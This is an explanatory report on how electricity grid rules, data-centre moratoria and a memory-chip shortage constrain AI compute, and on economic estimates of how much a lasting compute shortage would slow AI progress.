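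FERC had no general objection to cutting off data centres. In June it had accepted a service from the Southwest Power Pool, which runs the grid in the central United States. The service lets large customers connect for up to seven years before there is enough generation or network capacity to guarantee their supply. The important difference is probably that customers choose this service, while PJM would have imposed its version on any new customer that did not bring a power plant. Commissioner David Rosner agreed that data centres without critical functions should lose power before ordinary customers, but he wanted state regulators to make that rule and to use it only after voluntary reductions had run out.

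The decision leaves PJM dependent on 13 states and Washington, D.C., and they may choose different rules. A state with many data centres could protect them for their jobs and tax revenue, although a shortage on a shared grid can spread to neighbouring states.

PJM's other remedy, a one-time purchase of new capacity to cover the shortfall from its July auction, is also late. On 29 September FERC suspended the purchase until 28 February 2027, mainly because it was not satisfied with how PJM would divide the cost between local areas. National Law Review's *FERC Suspends PJM's Reliability Backstop Auction* adds that the new plants would not have to be ready until 2032/33, so the purchase may do little for the shortage in 2028.

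### What did the grid operators propose in November?

PJM answered the June order on 16 November with a "Fast Energization Process", which would study new data centres and new power plants together in a single 12-month cycle. The current separate studies can duplicate work, and a power plant planned near a data centre may make some new lines unnecessary. PJM says the process should be twice as fast as the current one. PJM also offers the new interruptible services more widely to large customers. Customers who choose them would have to show they can reduce demand within five minutes. PJM would suspend the service for 120 days after a customer's first failure to obey an instruction and end it after the second, according to Holland & Knight's *RTOs/ISOs Answer FERC's Large-Load Orders* (2026).

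This will not help anyone soon. The Vanguard USA reports that PJM expects to take the first applications in late November 2027. The first studies would therefore finish around the end of 2028, about six months into the year for which PJM could not buy enough capacity. Developers would then still have to wait for construction.

The Southwest Power Pool, another grid operator, would spread the cost of upgrades for a new site across all its customers, but only up to $500,000 per megawatt or $25 million, whichever is less. A 50 MW site would reach the $25 million limit, so a 1,000 MW site would get no more than that, or $25,000 per megawatt. The operator also proposes a service that cuts off a customer's supply whenever the local price exceeds $25 per megawatt-hour. That might suit a cryptocurrency mine or a site with its own turbines, but few AI developers would leave expensive chips idle so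 often.

Holland & Knight reports that New England's grid operator would require customers who want a guaranteed supply to bring new generation. FERC has just rejected a similar proposal from PJM, so its decision on New England should show whether it objects to the requirement itself or to the way PJM wrote it.

### Texas, Ireland and the moratoria

Texas can do what PJM could not, because most of the state is on its own grid, where FERC does not regulate wholesale sales. Senate Bill 6, a state law of June 2025, covers customers of 75 MW or more. Those that connect after 2025 must have equipment that lets the utility reduce or disconnect their supply in an emergency, when it would otherwise have to black out other customers. The law exempts some critical industrial sites and gas facilities. It also makes developers disclose similar requests to connect elsewhere in the state and pay at least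 $100,000 for the first study.

Ireland has gone further. In December 2025 its energy regulator ended the near-freeze on new connections around Dublin and instead required large new data centres to have generation or batteries, on site or nearby, that can cover their full demand. They must also match 80% of their annual electricity use with new renewable power in Ireland. The regulator covers the whole country, so it did not face PJM's problem of sharing authority with states.

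Other places have temporarily stopped construction, or tried to. In August 2025 the city of St. Charles, Missouri, adopted a one-year ban after residents objected to a project near the city's drinking-water wells. In April 2026 Maine's legislature passed a pause on data centres of 20 MW or more until November 2027. Governor Janet Mills vetoed it, partly because it did not exempt a project at a former paper mill.

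When a country limits new data centres, demand may move to its neighbours, as it did in Singapore. The government largely stopped approving data centres in 2019, then in 2023 awarded about 80 MW to four applicants that met strict efficiency standards. Meanwhile, developers built heavily across the border in Johor, Malaysia, where land and power were easier to get. Singapore had set its limits to save electricity and land, and it had no say over who used the Johor sites. Their users included Chinese companies that rented chips there.

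### How much demand fits if it is flexible?

Grid operators build for the few hours of highest demand, so most grids have spare capacity almost all year. In *Rethinking Load Growth* (2025), Tyler Norris and colleagues at Duke University calculated how much new demand could use that capacity if the new users could switch off at the peaks. They took nine years of hourly demand data from 22 grid regions, which cover about 95% of US peak demand, and added a constant new load to each region. Whenever the total would have exceeded the region's past seasonal peak, the new load had to use less power.

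| Energy the new load gives up each year | New load that fits in the United States |
|---|---|
| 0.25% | 76 GW |
| 0.5% | 98 GW |
| 1% | 126 GW |

Giving up 0.5% is equivalent to switching off completely for 44 hours a year (8,760 × 0.005). In the study, the reductions last about two hours at a time and are spread over about 177 hours, because a partial cut is usually enough. PJM could take 18 GW on these terms, more than the growth in data-centre demand it forecasts between 2025/26 and 2028/29.

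These are upper estimates, for two reasons. Norris and colleagues assume that power can flow freely within each region, but on 2 July 2026 PJM had trouble getting power to the area around Washington. They also assume that each region can still meet its past peaks. Where power plants have closed, as in PJM, a flexible data centre would have to reduce demand more often than they estimate.

In late 2025 Camus Energy, Princeton University and others tested parts of the idea by modelling six possible 500 MW sites in PJM, this time including the limits of the network. They found that sites with flexible demand and their own capacity could connect three to five years sooner. Camus sells software for managing such sites, so it has an interest in the result.

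In a small physical test in Phoenix in 2025, the start-up Emerald AI cut the power use of 256 chips by 25% for three hours during high demand, by slowing or pausing less urgent jobs. The test showed that software can reduce power use without stopping all work, but 256 chips are a tiny fraction of a large training cluster. The grid may also need cuts deeper than 25%. Norris and colleagues found that the new load could keep running at half power or more in nearly nine-tenths of the hours with cuts, but in the remaining hours it would have to cut by more than half.

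### Batteries, turbines and other people's air conditioners

Batteries or generators can cover the difference, so that the site takes less from the grid while its chips keep working. For a 1 GW site:

- Battery needed to replace grid power for two hours: 1,000 MW × 2 hours = 2,000 MWh.
- Cost at an assumed $250 per kilowatt-hour: $500 million, or about 1% of a $50 billion site.

If idle chips lose about $19 million of value a day, the battery pays for itself by bringing the site into service 26 days earlier. But the battery would not last through a winter storm that strains the grid for a whole day, so developers would still want generators.

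Some developers use gas turbines as their main power supply. xAI brought dozens of mobile turbines to Memphis while it waited for a larger grid connection, and environmental lawyers accused it of running them without the required permits. In July 2025 the county health department approved 15 turbines with a total capacity of 247 MW. On-site turbines avoid the utility's queue, but manufacturers of large turbines have backlogs of several years, and the site needs a gas supply and an air-pollution permit.

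A developer can also pay other customers to use less. T&D World's *PJM Board Seeks FERC Approval on Data Center Curtailments* describes a three-year agreement in which Google will fund, and Voltus will organise, up to 100 MW of flexible demand and small energy sources at homes and businesses in PJM. This is much quicker than building a power plant, but 100 MW is only about 1.5% of PJM's shortfall.

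Developers can also build abroad, as OpenAI and its partners are doing with a 1 GW site in Abu Dhabi. This may avoid a long wait for power, but developers that use American chips then have to deal with US export controls.

### Could governments use power to slow AI?

A government can delay particular data centres by refusing connections or building permits, without any new technology. But through the rules described here, FERC and PJM aim to protect reliability and other customers' bills, and much of FERC's work is meant to get data centres connected sooner. When FERC approved the co-location order, Rosner wrote that "saying no to innovation is not a winning strategy", and listed winning the AI race among his reasons (Mondaq's *FERC Clears The Way For Co-Location*). Even a strict flexibility requirement that took away the equivalent of 44 hours a year would lengthen a five-month training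 run by less than a day on average.

The rules also depend on how much power a site draws, regardless of what its chips are used for. At 1.5 kilowatts per chip, PJM's 50 MW threshold corresponds to about 33,000 H100s. PJM would treat a data centre of that size the same way whether it helped train a frontier model, ran a bank's software or recommended videos, and it would treat a steelworks that drew as much power no differently.

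Some supporters of a moratorium want to slow AI itself. In December 2025, Senator Bernie Sanders called for a national pause on new AI data centres so that democracy could catch up with the technology. He fears that AI will destroy jobs and enrich a few billionaires. In March 2026, he and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez proposed a bill to halt construction until Congress had passed safeguards. On this view, a crude limit is better than none while lawmakers decide on the proper rules. A moratorium may also win support from people who have never thought about AI risk but object to higher electricity bills or turbines near their homes.

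Opponents of a pause argue that it would also stop computing that nobody considers dangerous, that towns would lose jobs and tax revenue, and that it would help China, which has far less trouble finding electricity. Local bans are especially easy to avoid, as Johor's growth suggests. A national ban would be much harder to avoid, particularly if the government also restricted chip exports, but it would favour companies that already have large sites.

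Those companies could keep adding computing power at their existing sites. If computing per watt continues to improve by a factor of 1.34 a year, a developer that steadily replaced its chips could have about 2.4 times as much computing power after three years without using more electricity (1.34³ ≈ 2.4). That is far slower than recent growth, so a national freeze would slow the growth of computing power but not stop it.

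A rule aimed only at frontier training would be hard to write under existing electricity law. The Federal Power Act forbids undue discrimination between customers, so FERC would probably need a grid-related reason, such as the sudden power swings that training causes. States have more freedom and could, for example, require data centres to report large training runs in exchange for a tax break, though developers might then choose another state.

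## Which parts of the compute supply are short, and who goes without?

Even with a grid connection, a data centre needs equipment, and in late 2026 the scarcest part is memory. Many of the buyers who go without it have nothing to do with AI.

A component is in short supply if buyers who offer the going price cannot get it delivered, or if its price and waiting time are rising sharply. A high price alone doesn't show a shortage, since an expensive component can still be easy to buy.

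### How short is each part?

Memory is in short supply. Nearly every computer uses DRAM as its working memory, and high-bandwidth memory (HBM) consists of stacked DRAM chips. Large buyers negotiate DRAM prices each quarter. TrendForce estimated that these contract prices rose 45–50% for ordinary DRAM in the last quarter of 2025 and forecast another 55–60% rise for the first quarter of 2026, according to Evertiq's *DRAM and NAND Flash prices to surge in Q1 2026* (2026). If that forecast was right, prices more than doubled in six months (1.45 × 1.55 ≈ 2.2). Price growth has since slowed, and TrendForce expected a rise of 10–15% for the fourth quarter of 2026, according to EconoTimes' *TrendForce Sees DRAM Price Growth Slowing After 2026 Fourth Quarter* (2026). Even 10% a quarter compounds to 46% a year.

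Buyers have also had trouble getting deliveries. SK Hynix reportedly sold all its 2026 output and stopped taking orders for its main memory products, according to *AI Has a Memory Problem* from CSIS, a Washington think tank. In *The global memory shortage*, Ellis puts the wait for standard DRAM at more than 40 weeks. His company maintains older servers, so it gains when customers delay buying new ones, but the memory makers' own statements are consistent with his account.

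The evidence on advanced packaging and leading-edge wafers is thinner. Világgazdaság's *Milliárdok mennek AI-chipekre, mégsem készül elég* (2026), a Hungarian newspaper article from March, describes packaging as still short, although TSMC had been expanding it quickly. Fusion Worldwide's *Inside the AI Bottleneck* expects limits on both to last through 2027 and claims that suppliers could sell 20–50% more if they had the capacity. Fusion is a distributor, and distributors benefit from shortages. TSMC's chief executive, C. C. Wei, reportedly said in November 2025 that large customers wanted about three times the most advanced capacity the company had. The true gap is probably smaller, because customers' plans may include chips they will never order.

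Jensen Huang said in November 2025 that cloud companies had sold out of Nvidia's finished chips. Supply was still affecting companies' access to chips and rental prices in June 2026, according to eWeek's *AI Chip Bottlenecks Put Enterprise Plans Under Pressure* (2026). The H200s reportedly piled up in Hong Kong are an exception to the shortage, since China would not let most of them in.

Powered data-centre space was also scarce in the first half of 2025, when the property company CBRE found that only 1.6% of the space in the main North American markets was vacant, a record low. The waits for grid connections suggest that space has not become much easier to find since.

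### Why does AI use up so much memory?

HBM needs far more factory capacity than ordinary memory. Micron says that one unit of HBM takes the wafer area of three units of DDR5, a common type of DRAM, according to Blaze Media's *Smartphone and laptop prices are rising. Here's why they won't stop* (2026). TechInsights' *The DRAM Supply Gap That Years of Spending Cannot Close* gives the same ratio. Suppose that a factory making 100 units of ordinary memory a month moves 30% of its wafers to HBM:

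- Ordinary memory: 100 − 30 = 70 units.
- HBM: 30 ÷ 3 = 10 units.
- Total: 80 units, a fifth less than before.

The world's supply of memory can shrink even while every factory runs at full capacity, because a wafer yields only a third as many gigabytes of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) as of ordinary memory. By 2027 a single Nvidia processor could carry 384 gigabytes of HBM, according to CSIS's *The United States’ Accelerating Memory Chip Crunch*. The same wafers could have produced 1,152 gigabytes of ordinary memory, enough for 72 laptops with 16 gigabytes each. At TrendForce's forecast price of $3 to $5.50 per gigabit for HBM4, the newest generation, that processor's memory would cost about $9,200 to $16,900.

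AI servers need ordinary DRAM too. OpenAI reportedly made agreements in 2025 for up to 900,000 DRAM wafers a month, about 40% of world output, though it may take fewer. Inference adds to demand because a model has to keep a running record of each conversation in fast memory while it answers. CSIS expects data centres to take about 70% of all memory produced in 2026.

The three main HBM makers, Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron, also dominate ordinary memory. They took 87% of all DRAM revenue in the third quarter of 2026, according to TrendForce figures in a Taiwanese news report, 聯合新聞網's *TrendForce：北美CSP追加訂單驅動 第3季DRAM產業營收季增24.5%*.

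A new memory factory costs $15–20 billion and takes several years to start production. Micron expects the first wafers from its next Idaho factory in mid-2027 and from another in late 2028, while its New York factory will not open until after 2030.

The makers could also have started building sooner. IDC (2026), a market research company, blames the shortage mainly on AI demand but also on "deliberate supply discipline" by producers who put profit ahead of volume. No government chose this shortage, but the makers' caution has prolonged it, and they have benefited. DRAM revenue passed $192 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to Evertiq's *DRAM revenue jumps 24.5% as cloud giants keep ordering* (2026), which is more than the $165 billion the entire memory industry, including flash storage, sold in all of 2024.

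### How do sellers and laboratories ration?

Memory makers serve customers with long-term contracts first. Micron has 16 such agreements, with $100 billion of business still to deliver. The agreements set minimum prices and require cash deposits. In return, customers get a more certain supply and often a price ceiling. TrendForce says that price ceilings in long-term contracts cover nearly half of all DRAM purchases.

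Buyers without price ceilings bear more of the increase. If ceilings covered half the market and held its price rise to 5% in a quarter when the average rise was 12%, the other half would pay about 19% more. Prices have risen most on the spot market, where memory is sold for immediate delivery. *Global RAM Shortage and Price Hikes* (Fattahi, 2026) reported in January that spot prices for DDR5 had quadrupled since September 2025.

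Forecasts of supply also depend on whose supply they describe. Han (2026), in *DRAM price gains fall short as supply shrinks up to 50%*, cites industry sources who expected the leading makers' supply to fall by 30–50% for two to three quarters, whereas TrendForce expected shipments to keep growing in the fourth quarter. Both forecasts could be right if Han's sources meant the memory left over for buyers without large contracts.

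The biggest cloud companies can pay almost any price, but it is taking over their budgets. TrendForce's *Memory Prices Soar* (2026) forecast in August that their capital spending would rise 98% in 2026 and another 50% in 2027, with memory's share growing from 47% to 68%. If they spent 100 in 2025, the forecast implies:

| | 2026 | 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| Total capital spending | 198 | 297 |
| Memory | 93 | 202 |
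| Everything else | 105 | 95 |

Spending on processors, buildings, power equipment and everything else would fall by about 9% in a year when total spending rose by half. That seems unlikely for companies trying to expand quickly, and TrendForce has since become more cautious about demand. Even so, a large increase in capital spending may buy much less additional computing power than the headline figure suggests.

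AI laboratories have to ration computing power among their own users and researchers. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, told CNBC in early 2026 that limited supply was "constraining a lot of the deployment for sure", because Google had more demand for its Gemini models than it could serve. He said it also constrained research "a little bit", since researchers need many chips to test an idea at a realistic scale, according to Financial Express' *Supply chain issues ‘a choke point’ for AI development*. Google designs its own chips, but Hassabis said a few suppliers still make the key components.

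OpenAI and Anthropic described similar problems in 2025. In August, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told reporters that the company had better models it could not offer for lack of capacity. That month Anthropic introduced weekly usage limits for subscribers, which it expected to affect fewer than 5% of them. It said some customers had been running its coding tool around the clock and others had been sharing accounts, so scarce computing power was only part of the reason for the limits. Parekh (2026), a technology analyst, wrote in his newsletter *AI* in September 2026 that memory would remain a major issue for both companies through 2027. This is his own judgement, and neither company has published figures that could be used to check it.

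Usage limits and higher prices free chips for research, while looser limits bring in revenue that pays for more chips. OpenAI's roughly even split in 2025 between inference and research suggests that it could not give either one clear priority. Hassabis's remarks imply that Google would sooner let customers wait than make deep cuts to research.

### Who goes without?

CSIS expects smaller companies, universities and even governments to face higher prices and less access to computing power. These buyers rarely order enough to win a long-term contract, and a university with a fixed grant buys less when prices double.

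The makers of phones, computers and cars compete for the same wafers. DRAM can account for up to 30% of the parts cost of a phone or laptop. Dell expected to raise computer prices by 15–20% going into 2026, and Apple raised prices on new products in June. Phone makers have cut production. Memory makers moved the freed capacity to servers, so phone makers' allocations stayed tight, according to 聯合新聞網's *集邦：AI Server增量需求支撐第4季記憶體合約價漲勢 DRAM季增10-15%*.

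Carmakers spend little on memory but cannot easily change suppliers. Bouchaud and Hrishikesh S (2025), analysts at S&P Global, estimate that the DRAM in a car is worth less than $10 in some basic models and more than $100 in high-tech ones. Even if that cost doubled, it would add little to the price of most cars, but a missing chip can stop the production line, and stockpiles would only delay the stoppage. Carmakers have to test and approve each component, and one system's memory chip often will not work in another.

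In June 2026 a coalition of trade associations, whose members include carmakers, telecoms companies and medical device makers, asked the Trump administration to help increase production in the United States and allied countries and to make sure that consumer industries got a share of existing supply. The three memory makers replied that intervention could distort the market.

Some American companies want to buy memory from China instead. Apple has argued for limited use of Chinese memory in non-sensitive consumer products. But the Pentagon lists China's two main makers, CXMT and YMTC, as linked to the Chinese military, and US export controls restrict the equipment they can buy. Controls meant to hold back China's chip industry therefore also make it harder for American buyers to escape the shortage. *Between a Rock and a Hard Place* (Williams, 2026) describes a choice between immediate needs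 and longer-term risks.

Countries without a large cloud company or electronics maker are badly placed, because companies sign these contracts and few governments have one that can sign for them. Their universities and ministries must pay the market price or rent from foreign clouds. Their consumers suffer too, and the research company Counterpoint considers price-sensitive phone buyers in emerging markets especially exposed. China is better placed, despite US controls on HBM, because it has its own memory makers. Tencent has signed a three-to-five-year contract, worth nearly $3 billion, to buy ordinary DRAM from one of them, CXMT.

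### Could the shortage turn into a glut?

Memory makers remember the last glut. Demand was weak and factories overproduced in 2022, and by the first quarter of 2023 the industry had 31 weeks of memory in stock, according to TechInsights' *The Chip Insider®*. Micron lost $5.8 billion in its 2023 financial year. Conditions returned to normal in 2024, and the shortage followed within about two years. This pattern has repeated for decades because factories ordered when demand peaks often open after it has cooled. Ben Bajarin, an analyst quoted in Tom's Hardware's *A deeper look at the tightened chipmaking supply chain*, says everybody in the industry is "very concerned about overcapacity".

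Current orders may also exaggerate demand. A buyer who needs 100 units and fears getting only a third of what it asks for may order 100 from each of three makers, bringing total orders to 300. When supply improves, the buyer cancels the extra orders. Counterpoint Research's *Memory Solutions for Gen AI Part 38* warns of double ordering, and *From AI Data Centres to Your Next Smartphone*, by the Canadian think tank CIGI, mentions reports of hoarding by traders and large manufacturers. The new contracts should limit double ordering, at least among the customers who sign them, because deposits and minimum prices make cancelling more expensive.

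Chips can also sit idle for lack of electricity. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, said in November 2025 that his company could end up with chips it could not plug in because it lacked buildings with power. Those idle chips are still unavailable to other buyers, so a university faces the same shortage. But companies that cannot power their chips will eventually stop ordering more, and chipmakers may then find that they have built too much.

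Forecasters disagree about when that could happen. The estimates in *AI Has Rewritten the Semiconductor Memory Cycle* (Masters, 2026) and *Memory Solutions for Gen AI Part 27* (Hwang, 2026) were published early in the year. *Trendforce*, an article from the Swiss electronics retailer Digitec, compares the makers' views with TrendForce's newer forecast.

| Forecaster | Date | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
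| Masters, Gartner | February 2026 | DRAM tight through 2030, with little relief from new factories before 2028 |
| Hwang, Counterpoint | March 2026 | Turning point probably in 2028 |
| Micron | September 2026 | Financial years 2027 and 2028 much tighter than 2026 |
| SK Hynix | Autumn 2026 | Demand exceeds supply until 2030 |
| TrendForce, main scenario | November 2026 | DRAM prices level off in late 2027 and fall from early 2028 |
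| TrendForce, pessimistic scenario for makers | November 2026 | DRAM prices fall from the last quarter of 2027 |

Memory makers have an incentive to predict a long shortage because the prediction helps them negotiate. Acer's chief executive, Jason Chen, has accused them of hyping the shortage to protect their margins, according to Tom's Hardware's *Memory shortage could ease years earlier than RAM makers claim*. But the makers know their own order books and construction schedules better than anyone else. They disagree with TrendForce partly because its forecast covers the price of ordinary DRAM, while they are talking about all memory, including HBM. Laptop memory could become cheaper in 2028 while HBM for AI chips is still short.

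TrendForce expects supply to grow steadily, and Counterpoint expects DRAM capacity to rise by 50% between 2026 and 2028. Demand is harder to predict, and much of it now depends on governments. TrendForce says buyers are reviewing their plans partly because of limits on electricity, stricter policy on data centres after the US midterm elections, and the November rule on remote access to chips. Chinese cloud companies have already cut their orders for server memory, but demand was still strong enough in November that North American ones took most of the memory this freed.

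Howell, whose September study for CSIS covers shortages in many industries, also warns of future overcapacity. A glut would help universities and phone makers. Memory makers would lose less than they did in 2023 if customers honoured the minimum prices in their contracts, but the cloud companies and AI developers that signed those contracts could end up paying more than the market price.

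## Would a lasting compute shortage slow AI progress?

A lasting compute shortage would almost certainly slow AI progress, but estimates of the delay differ widely. The delay could be modest if researchers can keep finding better methods with the chips they already have. It would be longer if finding and using better methods takes more and more compute, because the shortage would then slow improvements in methods as well as growth in compute.

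### How does compute turn into progress?

A larger training run usually produces a more capable model, and developers also use compute for experiments that show which methods to use in that run. Reasoning models use more compute on each answer because they work through a problem at length before replying. Deployment brings in revenue that pays for more chips. Todd (2026), in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, calculates that the combined revenue of leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an eightfold annual rate in the part of 2026 he could measure. In a shortage, extra revenue buys fewer additional chips and mostly drives up their price, because factories cannot make them any faster.

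*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) treats running AI systems that do research themselves as a separate, newer use of compute. According to *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026), OpenAI said in July 2026 that the share of its research compute going to internal coding by AI had grown 100-fold in six months.

A shortage probably affects users first, as it seems to have done at Google, because a company can tighten usage limits overnight. Experiments are probably cut next. The final training run is the easiest to protect because it uses relatively little compute. It took only about 10% of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024, according to an Epoch AI estimate that Cunningham and colleagues cite. OpenAI probably had 1.7 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, which could supply about 15 billion H100-hours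 a year. A training run the size of Grok 4's, which took 246 million H100-hours, would use less than 2% of that. A developer could therefore protect its largest runs for some time, but it would have fewer experiments to guide them and less revenue to pay for the next ones.

### How fast is training compute growing?

Epoch AI estimates that the compute used to train the largest language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. Faster chips account for a factor of about 1.6 a year, since Del Sozzo and colleagues found that the speed of Nvidia's data-centre chips on 16-bit numbers doubled every 1.43 years. The remaining factor of about 3 came from using more chips, running them for longer or using them better. If a shortage cut the growth in training compute to twofold a year, faster chips would supply most of that growth. Inference would improve more slowly than training, since it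 often depends on memory bandwidth, which took more than three years to double.

Developers have published little about their training runs since 2024, so the fivefold rate is now partly an extrapolation. Spending is easier to track. According to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026. Its spending is growing fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold, though higher memory prices account for part of the increase.

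### Why do estimates of efficiency range from 3 to 60?

Algorithmic efficiency rises when developers need less compute to reach the same capability. If it triples in a year, developers next year will need a third of the compute they need now. Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, reports that past estimates range from 3 to 60 times a year. Many are near the low end. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* lists three estimates of about 3 or 4 times a year, from Epoch AI, Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei and a team led by Hans Gundlach. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* allows for 10 times a year or more.

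The highest and lowest figures measure different things. The highest comes from *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, a paper by MIRI, a research institute that wants governments to be able to halt AI development. For a given score on a set of tests, the paper identifies models that reached it with less training compute than any model before them. This measures how quickly developers can catch up with a level that someone has already reached. Those developers know the level is achievable and may use distillation, advantages that a developer at the frontier lacks.

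Estimates also differ in how much of training they cover. In the studies that Cunningham and colleagues review, efficiency in the initial training stage alone improves about threefold a year, while estimates for all of training range from 3.5-fold to tenfold a year.

Even a single method can give very different answers. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, combined 38 tests into one capability score and modelled it like this:

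- Capability = k × ln(training compute) + b, where k is the benefit of extra compute and b is the quality of the methods.
- Yearly efficiency gain = e^(yearly rise in b ÷ k).
- Central estimate: e^(0.297 ÷ 0.168) ≈ 6.

The estimate of k, which measures how much capability extra compute adds, comes from comparing models of different sizes within three generations of Meta's Llama. The Llama 2 models imply that better methods make compute 4 times as effective each year, the Llama 3.1 models imply 20 times, and the full range is 1 to 50 times. If extra compute adds little capability, matching a given improvement in methods takes a great deal of compute, so a small error in k has a large effect on the result.

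The low estimates are the better guide to how a shortage would affect the best models, while the high ones are more useful for predicting how soon other developers could reproduce today's models.

### How long would a slowdown delay progress?

Analysts multiply training compute by efficiency to get "effective compute". Suppose that efficiency improves threefold a year whatever happens to hardware, and that a shortage cuts the growth in training compute from fivefold to twofold:

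- Growth in effective compute without the shortage: 5 × 3 = 15 times a year.
- Growth with the shortage: 2 × 3 = 6 times a year.
- Time to a hundredfold gain without it: ln 100 ÷ ln 15 ≈ 1.7 years.
- Time with it: ln 100 ÷ ln 6 ≈ 2.6 years.

Using the central value of k from Ho and colleagues, a hundredfold gain is worth about three-quarters of the difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5. The shortage would delay an advance of that size by less than a year. With faster gains in efficiency, it matters less:

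| Yearly efficiency gain | Hundredfold gain, compute growing 5 times a year | Compute growing 2 times a year |
|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 1.7 years | 2.6 years |
| 10 times | 1.2 years | 1.5 years |
| 60 times | 0.8 years | 1.0 years |

### Does better efficiency itself need more compute?

The example assumes that researchers would find better methods just as quickly with less compute. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, assume the opposite, that progress in methods depends entirely on compute for experiments. In their model, halving the growth rate of compute eventually halves the growth rate of efficiency too. (These are logarithmic rates, so half of a fivefold yearly increase is about 2.2-fold.)

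In the example, slowing hardware growth from fivefold to twofold a year cuts its growth rate to 43% of what it was (ln 2 ÷ ln 5). If efficiency growth slowed in proportion, efficiency would improve only 1.6-fold a year instead of threefold, and effective compute would grow 3.2-fold. The hundredfold gain would then take about 4 years, a delay of 2.3 years instead of 0.9.

Whitfill and colleagues applied their model to the length of software tasks that AI can complete, measured by how long the tasks take people. They used OpenAI's spending projections, in which growth slows from about 2028. With that slowdown, AI would succeed at half of month-long tasks in 2033 instead of 2029, and would reach 80% reliability seven years later than it otherwise would. These dates already look too late, because they extend a trend in which task length doubled every seven months. Chan, Winter and colleagues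 (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, put the doubling time since 2024 at about three months. The link between compute and efficiency is more durable than the dates, but the model assumes that link rather than proving it.

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, used yearly data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024 to estimate whether AI companies can replace research compute with more or better researchers. The answer depended on how they counted compute. Researchers were a good substitute for compute when they counted all research compute (an elasticity of 2.58, where anything above 1 means that one can largely replace the other), but hardly a substitute at all when they counted only how many experiments a company could run at close to the size of its best models (an elasticity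 of about zero).

The data are too weak to show which of these results is right. They include only 27 observations, and Whitfill and Wu had to assume that every company's research compute was always a third of its training compute. But Epoch AI's estimate for OpenAI in 2024 suggests that experiments took about nine times as much compute as final training runs. Better figures from the companies would help more than another statistical model.

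There is firmer evidence that some improvements help only at large scale. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) examined an earlier estimate that language models became 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. They retrained small models with and without many of the improvements from those years, and could explain less than a tenfold gain. Much of the rest seems to come from the transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, which replaced the older LSTM design. A transformer needed 7.9 times less compute than an LSTM to reach a modest level of accuracy, and 29 times less to reach a higher one.

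Gundlach and colleagues estimate that two changes with this property, the transformer and a better balance between model size and data, account for 88% of the gains they could reconstruct, on a logarithmic scale. Part of what looks like a steady flow of new ideas therefore came from using the same ideas on a larger scale. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* also concludes that the gains would have looked far smaller if compute had not grown. But Gundlach and colleagues trained models with at most 29 million weights, so their figures for 2023 are extrapolations.

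Large scale may also matter for discovering new methods. In Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities*, a University of Chicago team reports that the largest past advances took a lot of compute to develop and validate. Cunningham and colleagues give a good reason not to read too much into this history. Developers may have looked for methods that work at large scale because they expected to have more compute every year. In a long shortage, they would have reason to look for methods that work at smaller scales, but nobody knows how many exist.

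The actual delay is probably between those in the two versions of the example. If hardware growth slows to a doubling each year, a reasonable guess is that each hundredfold gain would take one to two years longer.

### How far can growth continue to 2030?

In August 2024 Epoch AI published *Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030?*, which examined four limits on scaling: electricity, chip production, training data and latency. Latency is the time data take to move through and between chips, and it limits how quickly a training run can finish, however many chips it uses. The study concluded that a run of about 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP, some 10,000 times the size of GPT-4's, would be feasible by 2030. Electricity was the tightest limit, followed by chips.

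That is 400 times the size of Grok 4's training run in 2025. Developers would reach it in early 2029 if training runs grew fivefold each year, but not until 2034 if they doubled each year.

Later work has mostly made the obstacles look larger. In 2025 Epoch AI and the Electric Power Research Institute projected that the largest training runs would need 4–16 GW by 2030, whereas the 2024 study's estimate of the power a single campus would get was 1–5 GW. Yafah Edelman and Anson Ho of Epoch AI argued the same year that growth would slow because larger clusters take longer to plan and build. Developers have been making their runs longer, but Luke Emberson and Edelman expect that to stop by around 2027, because a competitor that starts later with better chips and methods could finish first. Data may also run short. Chan and colleagues report that internet text is on course to grow too slowly to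 support even the current rate of progress after 2028.

In a 2026 discussion of his essays on AI and compute, the philosopher Toby Ord said he expected "appreciable slowing" from 2027. He had argued in 2025 that much recent progress came from reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and learns from its successes. Expanding this took little extra compute while it was a tiny share of the training total, but once it is a large share, each further expansion takes as much compute as expanding the whole training run.

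Spending had not slowed by November 2026, so Ord's forecast is still untested. If he is right, progress would slow even without a chip shortage, so it would be hard to tell how much of a slowdown during a shortage was due to the shortage itself.

### Could AI researchers make up for missing chips?

Chan and colleagues, who include senior figures from OpenAI and Anthropic, make the main case that progress could speed up without more hardware. They estimate that once AI can do expert research using no more compute than today's models need to run, OpenAI's inference compute would support the equivalent of about 20 million researchers, with a range of 2 million to 200 million. The central estimate divides 10¹³ tokens (pieces of text) a day by 500,000 tokens for a researcher's day of work. These AI systems would then find ways to run more or better copies of themselves on the same chips. Based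 on historical data, Chan and colleagues think this growth could outpace the rising difficulty of new discoveries and make progress ten times faster within about a year and a half of full automation.

But that calculation leaves out any bottleneck in compute or data, just as Whitfill and colleagues leave out any contribution from researchers. Chan and colleagues also warn that their historical data come from years when compute was growing fast, and so probably overstate what researchers could achieve without that growth. In a shortage, running 20 million AI researchers would also take up the chips that serve paying customers.

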